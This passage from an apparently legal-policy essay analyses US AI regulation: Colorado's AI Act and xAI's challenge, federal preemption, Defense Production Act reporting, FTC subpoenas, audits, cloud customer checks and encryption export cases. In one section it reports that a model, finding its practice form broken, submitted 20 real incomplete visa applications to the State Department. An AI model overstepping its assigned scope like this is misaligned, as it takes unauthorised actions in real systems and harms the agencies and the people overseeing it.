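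The lawsuit suggests further improvements. AB 2013 has no statement of purpose, which made it easier for xAI to use a supporter's remarks as evidence of the legislature's motives. Stating who needs the information, and for what, would also help the state answer the objection about consumer curiosity. With a complete list of topics, developers would know when they had disclosed enough, and a redaction procedure would protect real trade secrets.

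Congress would face the same First Amendment limits. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on training-data disclosure for high-impact models. The commission would have to decide how much detail to require, which California left open.

Safer drafting may leave out the most useful thing a developer could publish, though, which is its honest opinion of how dangerous its model is. The First Amendment makes that opinion the hardest statement to compel, but outsiders can easily misread raw test scores without it.

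## Colorado's AI Act: limits on what a single state may regulate

California's AB 2013 only makes developers describe their training data. Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, would also have made them responsible for preventing discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 and signed its repeal two years later, before it took effect. Before the repeal, xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court on grounds that could limit many other state AI laws.

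### What the Act required

The Act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. "Algorithmic discrimination" meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included "impact", it covered unintended effects. For example, a hiring tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment might reject more mothers than fathers, although nobody designed it to.

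xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists what a developer had to do. It had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It had to give its customers documents on those risks, its training data and its tests for bias, and publish a summary on its website. If it learned that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

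The Act required deployers, the businesses that used the systems, to run a risk-management programme, assess the systems' impact and tell people when AI helped make a decision about them (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each rejected applicant counted as a violation, a tool that wrongly rejected 500 people could lead to penalties of up to $10 million.

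Discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal, but people turned down by software often can't find out why, as the European Commission argued in support of its own AI Act. Colorado's Act made the companies that could run the tests responsible for looking for discrimination.

### Objections, delays and repeal

When Polis signed the Act, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. He also noted that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, called it "really problematic". According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry feared that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado.

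The cost of complying with the Act can't be measured because no one ever had to comply with it, though companies that prepared early did spend money. The start date kept changing. At a special session in August 2025, legislators considered replacing most of the Act but only postponed it from February to June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Colorado's was also the only state law that President Trump had named in his December 2025 executive order on AI.

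Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, partly because legislators might soon rewrite the Act. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce it, or any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. Because both sides had agreed to the pause, the order is not evidence of whether the Act was constitutional.

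On 14 May, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

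The lawsuit may have hurried legislators along, but it probably didn't cause the repeal. The governor's working group had published a similar draft on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the April pause covers it too. Under the order, printed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction after the state adopts final rules. If the state adopted them in mid-December and the court ruled two months after xAI filed, Weiser could not punish violations from before late March. The order's wording doesn't limit this protection to xAI, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as covering enforcement against xAI.

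Businesses want more certainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which would not bind him later. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and complains that the state has not published a quantitative estimate of the rules' cost. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked the state in October for stronger rules.

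### Free speech, vagueness and equal protection

By mid-November 2026, no court had decided any of xAI's six claims, and Colorado had not filed a defence. Some challenges fail before a judge reaches the constitutional question. In *xAI v. Ellison*, xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people, but sued only five days before the ban took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it before suing, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

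The first of xAI's two free-speech arguments against Colorado's Act is that training Grok involves editorial choices, and that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to build Colorado's view of fairness into Grok's answers. The obvious reply is that the Act regulated hiring and lending. A state can stop an employer from posting a "whites only" job notice because it can ban the hiring practice, even though the notice consists of words. Similarly, a score that a bank uses to refuse a loan looks much more like part of the bank's conduct than like an editorial.

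The reply is weaker for a general-purpose model. xAI sells one underlying system as both a public chatbot and a business tool, so a change made for screening job applicants might also alter what Grok tells everyone else about race. The burden on xAI's other speech would be small if it could fix the business tool separately, which is a technical question.

xAI's best free-speech argument was probably the one against compelled disclosure. Colorado required developers to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", which is closer to the disputed judgements that courts have refused to let governments compel than to the facts about datasets that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose.

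A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI objected to "reasonable care", but that is the standard courts apply to drivers and doctors in negligence cases. It also objected that a "substantial factor" included any use of AI to generate content on which someone based a decision. That definition makes the Act broad, but not necessarily vague. xAI's objection to the exemption for efforts to "redress historical discrimination" was stronger, because the Act didn't specify whose history counted or how far back to look. The attorney general could have answered some of these questions in his rules.

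The Justice Department joined only the equal-protection claim. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the Act made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and that it exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

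On the first objection, the government reasoned that a developer who fears liability for unequal results will adjust them by race or sex until they are equal. Suppose a tool recommends 30 percent of one group's applicants and 20 percent of another's. Adding points to every score in the second group would close the gap, but it would be racial discrimination. It would generally have violated the Act too, because the Act protected every race and both sexes. A developer could instead find out which question causes the gap and check whether it predicts anything about the job. The government's reasoning, if it defeats Colorado's Act, also threatens federal employment law, which has allowed claims over unintentional disparities for decades. xAI's own complaint cites a pending claim of this kind about Workday's hiring software.

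The exemption was harder to defend. It allowed a company to use AI for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". If that only means advertising a job in more places, it harms nobody, but if it lets a company choose people by race, Colorado would have needed a compelling justification. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions made diversity a poor one. xAI also argued that the exemption rewarded developers who built AI to promote diversity. That is hard to believe for Grok, which has too many uses to have a sole purpose. A court could also have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

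The removal of the duty of care eliminated most of what the equal-protection claim challenged. xAI may amend its complaint, and its objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation across state lines could also apply to the new law.

### What Ross left of the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This implied limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law can violate it by discriminating against businesses from other states, by controlling commerce wholly outside the state, or by burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies.

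*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) narrowed these limits. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their challenge. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects beyond the state's borders, and the Court said the older cases were mainly about protectionism.

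The rule against state laws that discriminate against out-of-state firms still applies in full, but it doesn't help xAI. The company points out that no major AI developer has its headquarters in Colorado, but that alone doesn't mean the law favours local firms. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that burdened only out-of-state oil companies, because Maryland had no refiners of its own to favour.

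xAI's argument about extraterritorial reach is stronger. California's pork rule applied to sales in California, whereas Colorado's Act protected "any" Colorado resident, without requiring the person to be in Colorado at the time. xAI gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that has no offices in Colorado. If the clinic used Grok in a medical decision, xAI could be liable under Colorado law for something that happened entirely elsewhere. The opinion in *Ross* left room to challenge laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2022 against a Minnesota law that covered precious-metal sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world.

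But the Act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, where xAI has many users and customers. A judge could also have limited the Act to decisions made in Colorado, which would have protected the out-of-state clinic without freeing xAI from its duties for its Colorado customers.

Courts use the undue-burden test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to decide whether a state law's burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit. In *Ross*, some justices doubted that judges could compare a farmer's costs with the moral value of treating pigs well, but six of the nine kept the test in some form. Challenges under the test are still hard to win, and xAI would have needed better evidence. The company said it would have to change Grok nationwide and perhaps retrain it, but did not estimate the cost of either.

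xAI called the law's local benefit speculative because existing laws already forbid discrimination and Colorado's legislators had made no findings. It also cited several studies that test AI models for bias, to argue that the public doesn't need more disclosure. In one, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. But a state could reasonably use the same research to justify making companies check their models for bias.

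### How much does a patchwork cost?

Even if one state's law is constitutional, fifty different ones might be a bad way to regulate a product that companies sell nationally. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo by the attorney general, quotes the president's view that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The memo doesn't estimate the cost, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI laws.

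As with the three frontier safety laws, the cost of complying with many states' laws depends mainly on how much the rules overlap. Suppose complying with one state's law costs $1 million, of which $900,000 pays for testing and documents that any similar law would require. Complying with fifty similar laws would cost $5.9 million, because the $900,000 is spent only once, while complying with fifty unrelated laws would cost $50 million. The frontier safety laws mostly don't apply to small firms, but Colorado's duty of care applied to anyone who did business in the state and developed a high-risk system.

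Defenders of state laws reply that states copy one another and are acting where Congress has not. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Illinois based its safety law on California's and New York's and passed it with nearly unanimous support from both parties. It also reports that states have retreated, as Colorado did, from broad attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. If every other state had copied Colorado's original Act, companies would have had similar duties in each state, but fifty different enforcers could have interpreted "reasonable care" differently.

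State laws are converging much more clearly on frontier safety than on AI in general. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, on subjects from chatbots to hiring, and the ones that pass may not match. Colorado's own leaders wanted a national framework rather than fifty separate systems, and a month after the Act became law, Polis, Weiser and its chief sponsor wrote that they hoped it would prompt one.

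### Who can override a state law?

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law under the Supremacy Clause. A federal agency's regulation can too, if Congress gave the agency that power. An executive order instructs the president's own officials, so it can't override state law unless a statute authorises it to. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has made this argument against every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

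The order can still put pressure on states. It created the AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money under it. Weiser has said he would go to court if Colorado lost funding over its Act.

The Task Force has to persuade a judge like any other litigant. Under the memo, it is to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. *Ross* makes the first argument difficult, and the second works only if the state law conflicts with a federal rule. The Justice Department used neither argument in Colorado, and its announcement didn't mention the Task Force. The department may have chosen equal protection partly for convenience, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the government to join an equal protection case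 once the attorney general certifies the case's public importance.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Creates the Task Force and threatens states' broadband money | Signed, but overrides no state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation |
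| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, July 2026 | Would treat a law like Colorado's original Act as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House | Would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers | Not passed |

The FTC's statement, even if adopted, would carry less weight than a regulation. A judge would decide independently whether Congress meant to displace state law.

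Only a statute would settle the matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about those risks, and leading members of both parties criticised it.

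Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Those laws would survive if "new" covers only duties that states add later, but might not if it covers everything beyond the federal bill. The bill would not bar state rules for businesses that use AI, so most of Colorado's new law would probably remain.

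In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would preserve Illinois's audits, for example, but also much of the patchwork of state laws, and somebody would have to decide which of two different laws protects people more.

Congress had passed none of this by early December, and any pending bills will expire in January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue under the new Congress, though a federal standard has become possible.

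## Federal reporting rules and subpoenas: how far the government may look inside a developer

While Congress argues over what states may require of AI developers, federal officials can already demand a good deal of information from them under older statutes. President Biden's administration was the first to do so, through Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supplies, to make developers report large training runs to the government.

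### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or escaping human control. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described companies as about to begin reporting. The Commerce Department sent them a mandatory survey that month.

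In September 2024, the department proposed making this survey a permanent reporting requirement. Under the proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second would have had to do the same. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second could finish a 10^26-operation run in about 12 days.

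The department would then have sent the company questions on at least four subjects:

- its current and planned training, and how it protects that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they keep them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and what the company did about them
- anything else about the model's safety, reliability or risk to national security

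The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to follow-up questions. If it stopped doing anything reportable, it would still have had to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final.

### Can a defence-supply law support routine reporting?

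Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and inspect premises where "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

The Commerce Department argued that AI had become part of the defence industry, since manufacturers use it in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The government also wanted to prepare for enemies using such models to develop weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting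 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) similarly presented the rule as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the fullest case against this use of the Act. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that information collected under it must serve the Act's purpose of securing supplies for national defence. Past presidents used the Act to expand mining, build a pipeline and speed up vaccine production. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order also mentioned bias, fraud and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence. Mehra suspects that the real purpose of the reports was to help officials write future regulations.

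Those are better arguments against the order than against the rule, which the department justified by national defence, not by concerns about bias or jobs. Mehra also thinks courts would probably accept a disclosure order aimed at foreign threats, and the rule was fairly close to that. The best remaining objection is that the department's reasoning has no obvious limit. The military also buys food, steel and accounting software, so the same argument could support permanent reporting requirements for most of the economy.

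Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political importance. The doctrine looks hard to apply to a rule that covered at most 15 companies and did not let the government block a model. The objection would be much stronger if the department used the reports to decide which models a company could release.

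No court ruled on any of this before Trump revoked the order. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, although it used one of the Act's milder powers. The Act also lets the president make companies accept defence contracts. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

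The Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent rule because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list the reporting power among the permanent provisions. The latest expiry date was 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the expiring powers to 2031. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, one in October and November 2025.

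### Where the burden estimate came from

The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It gave no cost in dollars and didn't explain how it got the figure. It also thought the extra hours were too few to change the estimates for the larger survey programme that would have included the rule.

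Officials usually estimate the cost of a rule by multiplying the hours it takes by an hourly wage and then by the number of companies. California's estimate for risk assessments under its privacy law, which Rinehart examined, shows how much the total depends on these assumptions. The state's economists assumed 120 hours at $56.40, or $6,768 per company. If all 52,326 companies covered by the privacy law had to do an assessment, the total would be $354 million, but if only a quarter did, it would be $89 million. Paying outside consultants $148 an hour would multiply either total by about 2.6.

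The Commerce Department was even less certain about the number of companies, which it expected to be "between zero and 15". The earlier table's figure of 333 hours per company assumes there are 15. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

Rinehart tried his chatbot method on this rule, among others, asking three models how many hours the first year's work would take. The table shows one company's cost under each estimate, at the same two hourly rates used earlier for RAISE.

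| Hours for one company | Cost at $56.40 an hour | Cost at $395 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 280 (ChatGPT) | $15,800 | $110,600 |
| 333 (official total, shared by 15 companies) | $18,800 | $131,700 |
| 380 (Grok) | $21,400 | $150,100 |
| 1,000 (official total, shared by 5 companies) | $56,400 | $395,000 |
| 1,140 (Claude) | $64,300 | $450,300 |

For this rule, the three models' estimates are very weak evidence for Rinehart's conclusion that officials underestimate costs. ChatGPT's was below 333 hours, Grok's was only slightly above it, and Claude's looks high only if 15 companies share the work. The highest estimate is also four times the lowest.

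There are better reasons to think so. Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that it had significantly underestimated the work, though their members had an interest in saying that. The questions were open-ended, so nobody could know how long the answers would take. An estimate of paperwork hours also leaves out the cost of a delayed release or a leaked secret. Agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement to make these estimates, and 76 of the 200 estimates in the Government Accountability Office's 2018 review didn't convert hours into dollars.

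The figure could also be too high for some companies, because those that had answered the survey would only have had to report changes. Even if the true burden were 50,000 hours in total at $395 an hour, each of 15 companies would pay about $1.3 million, or about 1.3 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Compliance costs were a weaker objection to the rule than the legal questions or the danger of leaks.

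### The government asks again

The Trump administration at first preferred voluntary cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president was still defending this approach in late September 2026. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one.

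The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies published incident practices the next day, but these are voluntary.

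A task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one. To punish a company for not reporting, the government would need a statute, and if it relied on the Defense Production Act, it would face the same objections as Biden's order. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. State law doesn't create the duty either, because 20 unprocessed visa forms are probably far too minor to count as a critical incident under California's SB 53.

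### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can demand documents from AI developers without a new reporting rule because Congress has given it subpoena power. On 14 October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency can issue before deciding whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long. The demands asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

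According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, without naming the companies.

The FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which explains why it asked for marketing materials. If a company promised customers that it keeps its models under control while its engineers knew otherwise, the promise may have been deceptive. The FTC would have more trouble treating an escape during testing as unfair, because it would have to show substantial harm to consumers, and the known victims of this year's incidents were mostly other organisations.

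Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Neither company seems to have published a figure. Anthropic's warning is weak evidence of how large the costs will be. It was about to sell shares to the public, and companies doing so tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out.

Still, a subpoena can take more work than a reporting rule. Suppose 20 lawyers spend 500 hours each finding and checking documents. That is 10,000 hours, twice what the Commerce Department expected its whole rule to take each year. At $395 an hour, it would cost one company nearly $4 million. Preparing to testify would also take executives' time away from running the company.

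### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects company records as well as private homes. But courts give agencies more freedom to demand documents than to enter a building. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order that made salt producers report on how they were obeying an earlier court decree. An agency can demand information merely to check that a company is following the law, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

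A company that thinks an FTC demand is too broad can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw it. If the commission refuses, the company can withhold the documents, and the FTC must then ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. Judges seldom refuse to enforce a demand because of expense alone, unless compliance would seriously disrupt the business. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably do better negotiating deadlines and search terms than trying to defeat the demands entirely.

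The chance to object before handing anything over also decided *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing. The Court did not question the separate duty to keep a register, and it said an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing.

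Closely regulated industries get less protection. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant or prior review in only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even there, the inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the law must limit when and how officials carry them out.

### Applying the rules to an audit

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to hire an auditor. A broader law might require a developer to give an auditor its test results, security logs and access to an unreleased model. A developer could argue that even a private auditor is conducting a government search, because the law forces the company to let the auditor in. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989 about drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

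The search would probably still be reasonable if the law specified what the auditor may examine and gave the developer time to object. If the state must sue before it can collect a fine, a judge can hear the developer's objections first, as *Patel* requires.

A law that let officials enter a laboratory unannounced and fined anyone who refused would be much riskier. The government could argue that frontier AI is as dangerous as mining or guns and should count as a closely regulated industry. But the Court refused to put hotels in that category even though cities had long licensed and inspected them, and the oldest AI safety law has been in force for less than a year. Legislators could avoid the dispute by requiring inspectors to get a warrant. In an emergency, such as a model attacking a hospital's computers, officials could act without one.

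A developer could change or delete records before a hearing takes place. A law could therefore require the company to preserve its logs as soon as it receives a demand, much as the police could guard a hotel register. Keeping a few weeks of logs would cost little compared with shutting down a laboratory during the dispute.

### Trade secrets in government hands

An audit or report may reveal how a company trains its models, which would be useful to competitors. Publishing a secret, as laws such as California's AB 2013 may require, destroys it, but giving it to an agency in confidence does not. The constitutional question is therefore what happens if the agency later reveals it.

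*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) answers much of this. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides, and the agency could publish some of the data or use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court treated three periods differently:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No taking |
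| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Disclosure or use could be a taking |
| After September 1978 | Only limited protection, known in advance | No taking, because Monsanto accepted the terms in return for permission to sell |

When there is a taking, the company usually gets compensation, not an order stopping the disclosure.

Under the proposed Commerce rule, developers would have been in a position similar to Monsanto's in the middle period. The Defense Production Act makes developers' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so publishing a developer's training methods for any other reason could be a taking. If the president used the exception, the government could argue that developers had known about it. But Monsanto received permission to sell a dangerous product in exchange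 for its data, whereas AI developers would have received nothing, so a court might be less willing to find that they had accepted the terms.

Compensation is a poor remedy when the secret is worth billions, because if a rival learned how to train a better model, a court would have to guess how much revenue the developer lost. If foreign hackers stole the reports from the government, the developer might get nothing, because officials had not chosen to disclose them. Collecting every leading developer's security plans in one office would make that office a very attractive target. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

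An auditor can avoid some of this risk by examining a model on the developer's own computers and taking away only the findings, not a copy of the weights. The government would learn less than it would from testing its own copy, but it usually needs to know only whether the weights are secure.

### Should cloud providers identify their customers?

A developer that doesn't own enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider, which may know little about what the customer is doing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The idea came from an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. California's SB 1047 would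 have created a similar duty that was not limited to foreign customers.

The security case is that export controls on chips do little good if a hostile government can rent the same chips through a shell company. Large training runs are also hard to hide from the cloud provider. If each chip does 10^15 operations per second and the customer gets 40 percent of that, a 10^26-operation run takes 20,000 chips about five months. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay almost $140 million. Very few customers spend that much, so a provider could closely examine those who do without burdening the rest.

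But a provider can't know which small customers will become large ones, and it can't tell who is foreign without checking everybody. A rule meant to find a few dangerous training runs could therefore make millions of ordinary users show identification, including journalists and dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous. The provider might also have to look more closely at customers' confidential work to find out whether they are training a model. Some foreign customers would probably move to providers outside the United States, so American companies would lose business and the government would know less.

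The Fourth Amendment gives cloud customers only limited protection. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions, and two years later it held that customers have no Fourth Amendment right in their bank's records. The same reasoning probably covers a cloud customer's name and payment details, but it applies much less clearly to the customer's data and model weights, which are more like papers in a rented office than a bank's own records. In 2018 the Court limited the bank-records reasoning by requiring a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke the amendment, though the provider can object on its own behalf.

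Checking only customers who rent computing power above a threshold would address much of the privacy objection. Suppose a provider has a million customers and an identity check costs $10. Checking everyone would cost $10 million, while checking only the 500 who rent the most computing power would cost $5,000. The provider could then spend far more on each check and find out who really owns a suspicious company.

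A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among several accounts or providers. Moving data between distant data centres slows training, but a government might well accept the delay. Setting the threshold at a small fraction of a frontier run would make splitting harder and still exempt nearly all customers. Even that threshold would miss a hacker who rents a few chips to run a stolen model, which was closer to the problem the 2021 order was meant to solve.

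## Encryption export rules: is publishing code or model weights protected speech?

In the 1990s, the US government required an export licence before anyone could post encryption software on the internet. Programmers sued, arguing that this was censorship. Their cases matter again because a government worried about a dangerous AI model may want to stop its developer from publishing the weights. Laws such as California's AB 2013 raise the opposite free-speech problem because they require developers to publish information.

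### Asking permission to publish code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign communications, and the State Department feared that good encryption would let foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages. It therefore treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence.

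Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper, in source code (program text that people can read) and in plain English instructions, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

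The Snuffle code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself. It needed a hash function, which Bernstein had left out and which the rules let anyone export. He was partly making the political point that it was absurd to control encryption programs if people could easily build them from parts the government didn't control.

In 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but the licence requirement remained. Posting code online counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep people abroad from getting it. Showing code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export, could also count. The rules exempted printed code but not the same text on a floppy disk. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing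 encryption code but might need a licence for the electronic version.

Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision.

The main burdens that came up in court were delay and silence. Software vendors told the National Research Council that they had good reason not to criticise the rules in public, because they depended on the officials who granted licences. Junger said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and another programmer faced a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software. These people wanted the rules gone, and their accounts don't show how much research the rules suppressed, but they are good evidence that the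 rules silenced some people.

### What Bernstein and Junger decided

The Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely and let others test it. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. The majority responded that a computer can't use source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs. It also rejected the idea that any practical function, however small, stops code from being protected as speech.

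The majority held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint for three reasons taken together: they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. It did not hold that all software is speech and expressed no opinion on object code.

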